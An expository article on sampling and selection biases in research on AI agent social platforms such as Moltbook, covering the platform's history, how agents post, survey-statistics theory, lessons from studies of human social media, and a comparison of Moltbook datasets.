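# Sampling biases in observational studies of AI agent social platforms

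## What are AI agent social platforms, and why do researchers study them?

An AI agent social platform is a website where AI agents post, comment and vote while people mostly watch. An agent is a language model run by software that lets it act repeatedly without a new request from a person each time. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, chooses the model and writes its instructions. Since January 2026, researchers have collected millions of public posts from these platforms, mostly from a forum called Moltbook, and drawn conclusions about how AI agents behave. These posts are probably an unrepresentative sample, because operators, the platform's rules, its ranking system and human readers all affect which posts exist and which ones anyone sees.

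### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, a newsletter column from the following week, he described the site he wanted to his own AI agent, and they soon had a working prototype. Moltbook copies Reddit's design. Agents write posts in topic forums called submolts, comment on each other's posts in threads, vote posts up or down, and collect karma, a score meant to reflect other accounts' approval.

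Moltbook differs from Reddit mainly in how accounts access it. Agents act through the site's programming interface (API), with a program sending structured requests to the server. People can read the pages, but the site gives them no form to type into, which discourages human posting but doesn't prevent it. In the first week, Reece Rogers, a reporter at Wired, posted by hand after copying the format of the agents' requests. An "agent" on Moltbook is therefore an account, whether a program or a person writes through it.

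Moltbook grew in one burst. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports a single post on 27 January, 44 on the 28th, about 400 on the 29th and about 7,400 on the 30th. Within days the site claimed 1.5 million agents, which the security company Wiz traced to about 17,000 human owners.

On 31 January, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that a misconfigured database let outsiders post as any agent. The site went offline while its makers fixed the flaw and reset every agent's access key. Wiz published its own review two days later, and Fortune (2026) reported that Wiz researcher Gal Nagli had also been able to edit any existing post. The account name on a post from those first days therefore does not prove that the account's agent wrote it.

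Later in February the platform added a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep humans out. After submitting a post, an account must solve a maths puzzle in garbled text within a time limit. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) dates the puzzle to 25 February, when it entered the platform's instructions, but many earlier posts in the paper's data already carry a "verified" label, so some form of check may be older. The puzzle stops a person typing by hand but does little to stop someone who uses a script to pass it to a language model.

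On 10 March, Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta had agreed to buy the site. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* added that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs and that the companies had not disclosed the price.

Moltbook is still running but is much less active. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) provides the most recent large count, with 4,189,979 posts and 19.6 million comments collected by 6 October. About 10,000 new posts were still appearing each day, but the number of agents active each week had fallen more than tenfold from a peak of about 124,000 during the launch. Only a few dozen accounts a day were posting or commenting for the first time. In total, 184,909 accounts had posted or commented at least once.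 The site's own counter showed almost 2.9 million registered agents in June, so the great majority of registered accounts have never posted or commented publicly.

### What researchers hope to learn

People had watched language models talk to each other before. Platformer mentions Smallville, a 2023 project in which researchers at Stanford and Google placed 25 agents in a simulated town, and Act I, a 2024 project in which bots mixed with humans and with one another. In a simulation like Smallville, the experimenter supplies the characters, their goals and their memories, so some of the agents' sociable behaviour may just reflect that design.

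Moltbook's agents come from thousands of operators who had no experiment in mind, which is why De Marzo and colleagues call the site a "living laboratory". The agents' activity forms a naturalistic corpus, a record of behaviour that arose in ordinary use, not in an experiment. Researchers can use it to check whether laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory. For example, in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the output of interacting models narrows over time, an effect known mainly from closed settings. They collected 13.5 million posts and comments from 181,585 agents and found that agents' writing became less varied over the weeks and slightly more similar from one agent to the next. The finding comes from the 30,076 agents (about one in six) that ran on a regular schedule and wrote at least ten items, and Lai and colleagues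 limit their claims accordingly.

Some researchers are also interested in how agents behave as groups. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that herding, collusion and the spread of misinformation may emerge only when many agents interact, so testing models one at a time could miss them. They would call a population of agents a society only if it has members with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and enough scale and sustained interaction for collective patterns to form. Autonomy is the hardest requirement to meet. Trading algorithms interact in huge numbers, but they carry out strategies that people fixed in advance, so Lee and colleagues would call them a society of the firms that run them. They think no existing system meets all the requirements.

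Public data provide little evidence of how far Moltbook's agents decide things for themselves. De Marzo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully verify the agents' autonomy, but argue that there is too much activity for humans to plausibly control each interaction. That seems right for most comments, but a person could still be behind any particular post, and people have the most reason to plant striking ones. The model behind an account is usually unknown too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents name one in their profile.

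First reactions to the site varied widely. Huamani (2026) reported that Elon Musk saw the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI would surpass human intelligence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, based on screenshots that turned out to be fake, and within days was calling the site a dumpster fire. The technology writer Azeem Azhar, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, thought that communities and moderation norms had formed without a script. In the same report, Alex Imas pointed to a few posts with direct links to people marketing products. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called it "AI theater".

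In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reports finding both "science fiction slop" about consciousness and a useful guide to controlling an Android phone remotely in one afternoon of browsing. A few hours of browsing cannot show which was typical, because the posts one person reads may not be a representative sample.

### Terms for describing a sample

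The target population is everything a conclusion is meant to cover. The claim "Agents on Moltbook rarely reply to each other" covers all agents on Moltbook, including those nobody has observed. "AI agents rarely reply to each other" covers a much larger population, including agents that have never used Moltbook.

The sampling frame is the list or feed from which a study draws its data. Holtz used the posts and comments that the programming interface returned on 31 January. He notes that this frame excluded accounts that had registered but never posted or commented.

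The inclusion probability is the chance that a given post or agent ends up in the data. If a collector saves only the 100 top-ranked posts each day, a post that never ranks that high has an inclusion probability of zero.

Selection bias is the error that arises when inclusion is related to the thing being measured. Take an invented case. Of 1,000 agents, 100 write about consciousness. A study catches 80% of those, because their posts are popular, and 20% of the other 900. Its data then hold 80 agents of the first kind and 180 of the second, and it reports that 31% of agents write about consciousness when the truth is 10%. In general, if agent *i* has inclusion probability π*ᵢ* and measured value *yᵢ*, the average in a large sample is off by roughly

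Cov(π, *y*) / mean(π),

the covariance of the two quantities across the population, divided by the average inclusion probability. The error vanishes when π and *y* are uncorrelated. Sample size does not appear in the formula. With 100,000 agents and the same catch rates, the study would still report 31%.

A disposition is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way in a given kind of situation, under stated instructions. One example is the chance that a particular model, told only to post about whatever it likes, writes about its own consciousness. Counting such posts on Moltbook does not measure this, because the count also depends on what operators asked for, what the agents had just read and how often each one posted.

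### From an agent to a dataset

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger that runs continuously on the operator's own computer. A component called the gateway manages its connections and lets the model use tools. "Skills", which are mainly text files of instructions, add further abilities, and agents join Moltbook through one of these. The operator sends the agent a link to a file called skill.md, and the agent follows its commands to save the platform's files and register an account. The operator then claims the account by email and with a post on X.

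Self-selection begins before any agent posts, because an agent can appear only if its operator runs this sort of software and thought it worth sending to a forum. Lai and colleagues interviewed eleven operators. All were men, eight had a background in technology, and all described some wish to explore. Eleven volunteers cannot represent all operators, particularly since the researchers approached many people because their agents had produced unusual output. Still, it would be surprising if operators in general resembled the public.

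The operator can also influence what the agent posts through the choice of model and files such as SOUL.md, which sets the agent's character. In *Best Of Moltbook*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander supposes that prompts range from "Post about whatever you want" to finished text for the agent to paste in.

The heartbeat is the timer that wakes the agent. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour under some kinds of Anthropic login. Operators can change the interval, limit it to certain hours, pick a different model for these runs, or switch the timer off. Each time the agent wakes, it works through a checklist. The Moltbook entry that Willison copied on 30 January had the agent fetch a second file, heartbeat.md, from the platform's server and follow it if at least four hours had passed since the last visit. The platform soon cut this minimum to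 30 minutes. An agent that visits every half hour has 48 chances a day to post, compared with six for one that visits every four hours. A random sample of posts therefore overrepresents agents that post often, and studies that describe agents have to correct for this.

The wake-up routine has also changed. In May, OpenClaw's documentation still described operators keeping their checklist in a file in the agent's workspace. By October, recurring jobs had moved to a separate scheduler, and the default heartbeat prompt was for the agent to stay silent unless something needed attention. Posts from February and October may therefore come from agents with rather different wake-up instructions.

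Once activated, the agent downloads part of the feed, and the model receives those posts as text before it writes. Ranking therefore affects what agents write as well as which posts are visible, because agents draw on posts near the top of the feed when writing new ones. A thousand posts on one theme may be reactions to a few popular originals, so treating them as independent observations would be a mistake.

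The model then either writes something or doesn't, and if it doesn't, there is no public trace. A researcher can count the agents that posted a complaint about their operator, but not how many times an agent read the same thread without posting anything. Without that second number, the researcher can't calculate the rate needed to estimate agents' disposition to complain.

Rate limits, content filters and the puzzle can still keep what the model writes from being published. Together with promotion, removal and the instruction files, they make up platform curation. In the week after 25 February, two thirds of the posts Zerhoudi and colleagues collected were marked "pending". If the puzzle worked as described, their data include posts that ordinary visitors to the site could not see.

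Other agents can then comment and vote. Among posts that received any comments, the median wait for the first was 55 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 45.8% of posts received neither a comment nor an upvote, but 95.8% of posts by accounts with more than 1,000 karma got a response. Anyone who reads the site from the top of the rankings mostly sees posts by these high-karma accounts.

Finally, something has to collect the post. The crawler that De Marzo and colleagues run repeatedly requests the newest posts from the interface, then fetches each one with its comments, at most 100 per request. It caught essentially everything in the launch weeks and about 85% of new posts from June onwards. A post deleted before the crawler reaches it never enters the data. This produces survivorship bias, a form of selection bias in which the data include only what lasted until collection.

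The other way posts leave the site is through screenshots. Someone scrolling through the feed finds a post funny or alarming and shares it on X, where a journalist may see it. This is human amplification, and unlike crawling, it leaves no log of the posts that person skipped.

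## What did research on human social media learn about biased samples?

Suppose 0.5% of the posts on a forum are about a striking theme, and readers are fifty times as likely to see one of those posts as an ordinary one. If each striking post has a weight of 50 and each ordinary post a weight of 1, the striking posts contribute 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 and the ordinary ones contribute 0.995, for a total of 1.245. The theme's share of what readers see is 0.25 / 1.245, or about 20%, so it looks forty times as common as it is, even though every post is genuine.

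Researchers who study people on Twitter and Reddit have dealt with sampling bias for more than a decade, and survey statisticians have for much longer. Their work shows how large the bias can get and when it can be corrected.

### Why a large sample can still be wrong

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the gap between the average in a dataset and the average in the population it came from:

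error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that the dataset contains, so 260,000 posts out of 2.6 million give *f* = 0.1. The symbol σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity across the population, which is zero if all members have the same value. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation between the measured quantity and an indicator that equals 1 for members in the dataset and 0 for the rest, so it is positive if members with high values are more likely to be in the dataset.

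The result follows from the covariance formula for selection bias, Cov(π, *y*) / mean(π), with this indicator in place of the inclusion probability π. The indicator has mean *f* and standard deviation √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so its covariance with *y* is ρ × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × σ. Dividing by *f* gives Meng's version. Because the derivation is only algebra, the result holds for any dataset, however it was collected, as long as the recorded values are correct.

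Random sampling works because it keeps ρ tiny, at around 1/√*N* for a population of *N* members. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred. Without random selection, ρ need not be this small, and extra data help only by raising *f*.

Statisticians express the damage as an effective sample size. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) defines this as the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error, meaning the average of the squared error. A random sample of *m* members from a large population has a mean squared error of σ²/*m*. Squaring Meng's formula, setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

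effective sample size = *f* / ((1 − *f*) × ρ²).

With ρ = 0.05, a sample of 260,000 posts out of 2.6 million estimates the average about as well as 44 posts drawn at random (0.1 / (0.9 × 0.0025) ≈ 44).

Modest selection is enough to produce a ρ of 0.05. Suppose a theme appears in 10% of posts, and a crawler catches 14.5% of the posts on that theme and 9.5% of the rest. The theme will then make up 14.5% of the collected posts. The usual 95% margin of error for a sample of this size is about 0.14 percentage points, but the estimate would be 4.5 points too high.

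Meng used a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. At that value, 2.3 million responses, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. He calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports the same pattern in 2024. The poll's error for Trump was within the range expected from random sampling in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded ten standard deviations in California and Texas.

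The word "paradox" is probably too strong. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) that bias persists as a sample grows but does not increase. Shiro Kuriwaki, who had applied Meng's formula to surveys about vaccination, agreed, but added that bias makes up a growing share of the total error because the random error shrinks.

### The vaccine surveys

Researchers can rarely calculate ρ, because that requires knowing the true answer. Vaccination against COVID-19 was an exception, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of first doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three online surveys of American adults. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook's news feed. The Census Bureau's Household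 Pulse survey had about 75,000 respondents per wave, and the Axios-Ipsos panel had about 1,000.

By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated US COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. The Axios-Ipsos panel was about 4 points too high, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. A correlation of 0.01 between responding to the survey and being vaccinated is enough to reduce the effective sample size that much in a population of roughly 255 million adults.

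Small size does not explain the Axios-Ipsos panel's accuracy, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the benchmark. The panel recruited by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither. Only 21 respondents in one wave came from this offline group, but leaving them out raised the estimate by half a point, further from the truth.

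The errors also grew over the spring, so the two big surveys overstated both the level of vaccination and how fast it rose. Bradley and colleagues point out that this can happen even if people's willingness to respond stays the same. As vaccination came to depend more on personal choice than on eligibility, it may have become more closely related to whether someone answers surveys. Similarly, a theme could seem to spread on a forum because posts about it had become more visible relative to other posts.

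The Facebook survey's defenders replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accepted that it overestimated vaccination, but said its purpose was to detect quick, local changes, such as a sudden rise in symptoms, which takes a large sample. They also argued that ρ accounts only for sampling bias and misses other kinds of survey error. The first point is reasonable for symptoms, though the survey got the trend in vaccination wrong. The two sides disagree less than they seem to on the second, because Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error. Their ρ therefore includes every source of error, including badly worded questions, and they say it is then no longer strictly a correlation.

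### What counts as the population

In Meng's formula, the size of a dataset matters only relative to the population, which helps studies that cover most of Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues' crawler has had 85% coverage since June. At that level, √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is about 0.4, compared with 3 when *f* is 0.1. For a theme in 10% of posts, a ρ of 0.05 would cause an error of only 0.6 percentage points.

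This applies to claims about posts on Moltbook. For claims about AI agents in general, the same posts are a very small part of a much larger population, so a more complete crawl hardly changes *f*. Bradley and colleagues also point out that when a sample forms in several stages, the first stage at which it stops being representative usually does the most damage, because it acts on the largest population. For Moltbook, that stage is probably the operators' self-selection, which no crawler can undo.

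### Weighting, and when it fails

Weighting can remove the bias if the inclusion probabilities are known. The standard method, published by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson in 1952, weights each observation by 1/π, where π is its probability of inclusion. A post with a one-in-five chance of inclusion therefore counts as five posts. In the invented study from earlier, the unweighted share of agents writing about consciousness was 31%. Dividing the counts by the inclusion probabilities gives 80 / 0.8 = 100 agents who write about it and 180 / 0.2 = 900 who don't, so the weighted share is the correct 10%.

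Weighting reduces precision. A weighted sample of *n* is roughly as precise as an unweighted sample of *n* / (1 + CV²), where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example, the weighted sample of 260 agents is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 216. Many studies report this figure as their effective sample size, but as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes, it does not account for any selection bias that the weights failed to remove.

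The harder problem is knowing the inclusion probability π. In a classical survey, the statistician sets it before drawing the sample. In *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, Meng says that samples nobody designed are deprived of this probability, and posts on a platform are a clear example. Researchers then have to estimate π from visible characteristics, such as a person's age or how often an account posts. This works if, among members with the same visible characteristics, inclusion is unrelated to what the study measures.

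The vaccine surveys show how badly that assumption can fail. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not by education, and people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample, compared with 39% of adults. Household Pulse weighted by education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. How people got into the sample mattered more than the weights. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos panel using only age and gender, its estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high.

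If a post's probability of inclusion, π, is zero, weighting can't correct for its absence, because the post isn't in the data to be weighted. For example, a collection of screenshots contains only posts that someone shared, and no calculation on it can reveal what the other posts were like. Very small probabilities are almost as bad. A post with a 1 in 10,000 chance of inclusion would stand for 10,000 posts, so the chance inclusion of that one post could decide the result.

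### Selecting by popularity or by outcome

Selection can also create relationships that do not exist in the population. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 10% come from well-known accounts and 10% have a striking theme. The two are unrelated, so well-known and obscure accounts write about the theme at the same rate. A post has a 50% chance of becoming popular if it has either feature or both, and a 1% chance otherwise.

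| Kind of post | All posts | Popular posts |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known account, striking theme | 100 | 50 |
| Well-known account, ordinary theme | 900 | 450 |
| Obscure account, striking theme | 900 | 450 |
| Obscure account, ordinary theme | 8,100 | 81 |

Among the popular posts, 10% of those from well-known accounts have the striking theme (50 of 500), compared with 85% of those from obscure accounts (450 of 531). The gap arises because obscure accounts' ordinary posts rarely became popular, so researchers who studied only popular posts would wrongly conclude that obscure accounts are far more drawn to the theme. Statisticians call this collider bias. An account's fame and a post's theme both affect popularity, and the researchers selected posts by popularity. Collecting more popular posts would only give a more precise estimate of the same false pattern.

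A related mistake is selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases for the sample because they had the outcome under study. *Big Questions for Social Media Big Data* (Tufekci, 2014) gives the example of research on revolutions. Someone who studies only countries that had a revolution can find conditions they all shared, but cannot tell how often the same conditions occurred without a revolution.

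Tufekci mainly criticized the practice of collecting tweets by hashtag. During the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Turkey, use of the twenty main hashtags rose steeply on 30 May and had dropped off by 3 June. Tufekci had interviewed hundreds of protesters and followed hundreds of people online, so she knew that the protests had continued and even intensified. People had stopped adding the hashtags because everyone already knew the topic and tweets had a length limit. Someone with only the hashtag data would wrongly conclude that the protests had died down or that people had lost interest. She suggests using a hashtag to find users and then collecting everything those users write.

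The choice of hashtag also determines whose views a sample includes. In her samples, about 1% of tweets tagged #jan25, named for the date the Egyptian uprising began, were neutral, and the rest supported the revolution. Under #Bahrain, about 15% strongly opposed that country's uprising. A question such as whether angry messages spread faster could therefore have different answers under the two tags.

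Tufekci also describes a missing denominator. Researchers could count how many people retweeted a message, but not how many saw it and did nothing. The count of reactions was also incomplete, because Turkish users often shared each other's tweets as screenshots, which a search for quotes or mentions does not find. She counted more than 300 such screenshots in one hour among about 200 users she followed.

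### Comparing a sample with the whole

*Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared a sample of tweets with the full data, including the part left out of the sample, which most researchers never see. At the time, most academics used Twitter's free Streaming API, which returned every tweet matching a query until the matches exceeded 1% of all tweets on the site. Beyond that, it returned only some of the matches, and Twitter did not explain how it selected them. Twitter also sold access to every public tweet through a feed called the Firehose. For 28 days from 14 December 2011, Morstatter and colleagues sent both feeds the same query about Syria.

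The Firehose returned 1,280,344 tweets and the free feed 528,592. On an average day the free feed had 43.5% of the total, but its share fell on the days when people tweeted most about Syria.

Morstatter and colleagues then checked whether the missing tweets affected the results. For five days with different levels of coverage, they drew 100 random samples from the Firehose, each the same size as that day's free feed. The random samples ranked the ten most common hashtags almost correctly. The free feed often did not, and on some days its ranking was closer to the reverse of the true one. For long lists of hashtags, the two performed about equally well. Since the random samples were the same size as the free feed, the feed's errors in ranking the top hashtags must have come from how Twitter selected the tweets. On four of the five days, the free feed was also significantly worse than the random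 samples at recovering the topics of discussion.

The sample was even worse for finding influential users. On average, it included about four of the ten accounts that the most people retweeted on a given day, and on the worst day it included none. It captured 53 of the top 100, or 73 when Morstatter and colleagues pooled all 28 days. But it was nearly complete for tweets that carried a location, containing 90% of them, probably because the researchers had requested tweets from a particular area.

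A follow-up, *When is it Biased?* (2014), found that another free feed, the Sample API, really was a random 1% of all tweets. That sample was too small for studying many topics, but researchers could use it to spot periods when the larger feed was biased. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) reviews twenty editions of ICWSM, a leading conference on social media research, and traces how the field went from documenting who used Twitter to testing samples directly in this way. Nothing comparable to the Firehose exists for AI agents across all platforms.

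In *Caveat emptor, computational social science*, Gaffney and Matias (2018) noticed signs that a Reddit archive was incomplete. In some communities, comments appeared before there were any posts to comment on. Jason Baumgartner had released the archive, later part of the Pushshift dataset, in July 2015 and advertised it as "every publicly available Reddit comment," a claim that dozens of researchers might reasonably have taken at face value.

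Reddit numbers its posts and comments in order, so Gaffney and Matias could look for gaps in the numbering. They found 943,755 potentially missing comments and 1,539,583 potentially missing posts up to February 2016, or 0.043% and 0.65% of the respective totals. By June 2017, the gaps had grown to about 36 million comments and 28 million posts. Some of the missing numbers may belong to private communities or to no item at all, but Baumgartner retrieved a large number of the missing items after Gaffney and Matias told him about the gaps.

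*The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) argues that large-scale studies can safely disregard gaps of less than 1%, which is fair for an average over the whole site. But the gaps were very uneven. In 1,755 communities, at least 20% of the posts were missing, and gaps clustered around events that researchers wanted to study, including the months before a 2015 protest in which moderators shut down large parts of Reddit.

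Small gaps also add up over an account's history. If 0.043% of comments are missing at random, a dataset has a 35% chance of lacking at least one comment from a user who has written 1,000. Gaffney and Matias therefore rate the risk as highest for studies of user histories and networks, moderate for counts of activity, and minimal for training language classifiers. One group that had trained a classifier to detect hate speech repeated its analysis after filling some of the gaps and found no substantial difference.

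Even random data loss can bias measures of a network, because some relationships take more than one record to detect. Reciprocity, for example, is the share of directed ties, such as A commenting on B, that are returned. If a dataset keeps each tie at random with probability *q*, a tie that was kept appears returned only if the tie in the other direction was also kept, so the measured reciprocity is *q* times the true value. At the 41% overall coverage of Twitter's free feed, a true reciprocity of 20% would be measured as about 8%.

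### Errors of measurement and errors of representation

Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, organised these problems into a single framework. They adapted it from survey research, where researchers have long distinguished two sources of error. A measurement error occurs when a study does not measure what it is meant to measure. A representation error occurs when the people or accounts in the data differ from the target population. Sen and colleagues trace both kinds of error through each stage of a study, using the example of estimating a US president's approval rating from social media.

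| Stage | Measurement error | Representation error |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the concept | Positive tweets about the president may concern his private life, not how he does his job | |
| Choosing a platform | Length limits, "like" buttons and local norms change what people express | Twitter's users differ from voters, and some accounts are businesses or bots |
| Collecting data | A search for "Trump" finds "trump card" and misses "the president" | People who use other words drop out, and frequent posters count many times |
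| Cleaning and labelling | Software misreads slang, or a spam filter deletes genuine posts | Software guesses users' gender or location, with more mistakes for some groups |
| Analysis | Positive and negative words in one tweet cancel out | Weights describe all Twitter users, but those who discuss politics are different |

The framework is useful mainly because each kind of error needs its own remedy. A complete crawl reduces representation error, but it does not fix a classifier that labels every mention of "memory" as talk about consciousness. Nor would perfect labels make Moltbook's operators typical. Sen and colleagues do not estimate the size of each error, so researchers can use the framework as a checklist but not to determine which problem matters most in a given study.

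### What changes when the users are agents

In their framework, Sen and colleagues assume that an account "can be reasonably believed to represent a human actor," and they treat automated accounts as contamination that a researcher may have to filter out. On a platform for agents, humans contaminate the data instead. Swapping "human" and "automated" in the framework doesn't solve the problem, because other assumptions fail too.

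Twitter accounts corresponded to people closely enough, though never exactly, for researchers to weight them by age or gender and compare them with a census. On Moltbook, by the site's own count of agents, owners averaged almost 90 each in the first days. An account can also keep its name while its operator switches the model behind it or rewrites its SOUL.md. A study could count accounts, operators or models, and each choice gives a different population and a different *f*. There is also no census of agents to use for weighting.

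Independence is another. People influence each other, and Tufekci stresses that news events can move a whole society at once, so human accounts are not independent either. Agents can be much more alike than people, though. Thousands of them may run the same model and download the same skill.md. For groups of equal size *m*, the effective number of independent observations is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

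where *r* is the correlation between two members of the same group. Suppose that the 184,909 accounts that had ever posted or commented by October were spread evenly over five models, with *r* = 0.05. For a conclusion about language models in general, they would be worth about 100 independent observations. Adding accounts would barely help, because there would still be only five models. For a conclusion about those accounts alone, this particular correction would not apply, since the study would already have observed all of them.

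The last assumption does not hold for agents, which helps researchers. Many of the statistical methods above exist because nobody can put the same person in the same situation twice. Tufekci could ask protesters why they had stopped using a hashtag, but she could not rerun 3 June 2013 to see how often they would have kept it. A researcher who has an agent's model, its instructions and the text it had just read can run the same moment 1,000 times and count how often it posts. The total, including the runs in which the agent stays silent, is the missing denominator. These inputs are hard to get because few of Moltbook's agents name their model, and a public post does not show what its agent had read before writing it.

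## Why do studies of the same platform report different numbers?

Depending on the study, 56%, 60% or 93.5% of Moltbook posts never received a comment. Estimates of how often agents return each other's comments run from about 1% to almost 6%. These figures differ partly because the studies collected different amounts of the platform's data, and partly because they use the same name for different measures.

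### The main datasets

Most of the datasets come from programs that repeatedly query Moltbook's API, but the programs request different data. The program behind *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) requests the newest posts every two minutes. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) paged through the Top, New and Discussed feeds to the end, then opened each post separately. For *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) also found posts through feeds and recorded which posts each feed was showing at the time.

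Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released a smaller set, *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations*, in which GPT-5.2 assigned each post one of nine topics and one of five toxicity levels. For *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) joined the posts from one public dataset to the comments from another instead of crawling the platform themselves, and they described the result as complete.

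| Dataset | Dates in 2026 | Source of the posts | Posts | Comments | Accounts | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory Archive, Gautam and colleagues | 27 Jan–14 Apr | 50 newest posts every two minutes | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 | 175,886 that posted | No comments for most posts that had some |
| Moltbook Files, Brach and colleagues | 27 Jan–7 Feb | Three feeds, paged to the end | 232,000 | 2.2 million | 34,905 that posted | Placeholders replace spam and personal data |
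| Passau corpus, Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 Jan–9 Mar | Repeated API crawl, plus a second pass over 7,243 busy posts | 1,312,238 | 6,706,016 | 120,811 that posted | Some nested replies in long threads |
| Moltbook-Crawl, De Marzo and colleagues | 27 Jan–6 Oct | Newest posts, then each post with its comments | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | 184,909 | About 15% of new posts since June, some comments on the oldest posts |
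| TrustAIRLab, Jiang and colleagues | 27–31 Jan | Posts from the launch days | 44,376 | None | Names removed | No way to group posts by author |
| MoltGraph, Mukherjee and colleagues | 28 Jan–26 Feb | Feeds, then comments and profiles | 57,465 | 101,500 | 11,874 | Most posts from these dates |
| Joined set, Lu and colleagues | Jan–Mar | Two public datasets combined | 2,364,644 | 3,161,324 | 174,458 | Probably many comments |

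A longer collection period doesn't guarantee a larger dataset. MoltGraph covers thirty days but has a quarter as many posts as the Moltbook Files, which cover twelve days. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the top 1% of agents account for 29% of engagement, but this figure describes the accounts their crawler found, which may not be typical.

Comment totals differ even more. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded 2.2 million comments on a single day between 4 and 6 February, as many as Brach and colleagues collected from 27 January to 7 February. Threads flooded with spam are a likely reason. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts, or 0.8% of their total, that spam bots had filled with repetitive comments. Those posts contain about 10 million of the 19.6 million comments they collected. A crawler that collects every comment in such threads can therefore double its comment count without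 finding more posts. De Marzo and colleagues exclude the flooded posts from their analyses, so their results are based on about half of the comments in their headline total.

The two longest crawls have similar account totals but very different submolt totals. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, counted 183,565 accounts that had posted or commented by 31 July. De Marzo and colleagues had 1,344 more by 6 October. The difference is about 20 accounts a day, consistent with the few tens of new accounts a day that De Marzo and colleagues report separately. For submolts, the first crawl has 7,240 and the second has 33,324. Di Ciocco and colleagues count only submolts in which posts appeared, while De Marzo and colleagues also collected submolt records directly, so their total probably includes thousands of empty forums.

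### How a collector falls behind

The Observatory Archive's collector requests 50 posts at a time, 30 times an hour, so it can collect at most 36,000 posts a day. In March and April the median day had 20,421 posts, well below that limit. But Gautam and colleagues report 371,085 posts for 9 February and estimate that the collector captured fewer than 10% of that day's posts.

If posts arrived at an even pace, 515 would appear between one request and the next, and the 50 newest that a request collected would all come from the last 12 seconds. This tenth of the posts would not be a random sample, because many agents post on a timer, and an agent's posts might fall inside that window every time or never.

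It is unclear what the 371,085 counts. If it is the platform's total for the day, 36,000 is indeed just under 10% of it. But Gautam and colleagues also give the number as the peak in a chart of daily volume over their collection period, which suggests it counts posts in the archive. In that case, the platform's total for that day would have to exceed 3.7 million, almost as many as De Marzo and colleagues collected in eight months.

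The archive's overall size suggests that the 10% estimate is wrong. With a median of 20,421 posts a day and a usual maximum of about 35,000, the 45 days from 1 March to 14 April can account for at most 1.24 million posts. That leaves almost 1.4 million for the first 33 days, or about 42,000 a day, which is more than the collector could have collected at its documented polling rate. It probably polled faster than that or went back for older posts, and its coverage of 9 February may be much better than its makers think.

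The datasets differ even on which day was busiest. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that posting peaked between 11 and 12 February, at 148,897 posts a day.

The archive's comments have much larger gaps. Each post record includes the platform's count of that post's comments, and this count is at least one for 728,759 posts. The archive contains any comments for only 173,157 of those posts (23.8%). Gautam and colleagues attribute this to rate limits and to having started collecting comments on 2 February, six days after they started collecting posts.

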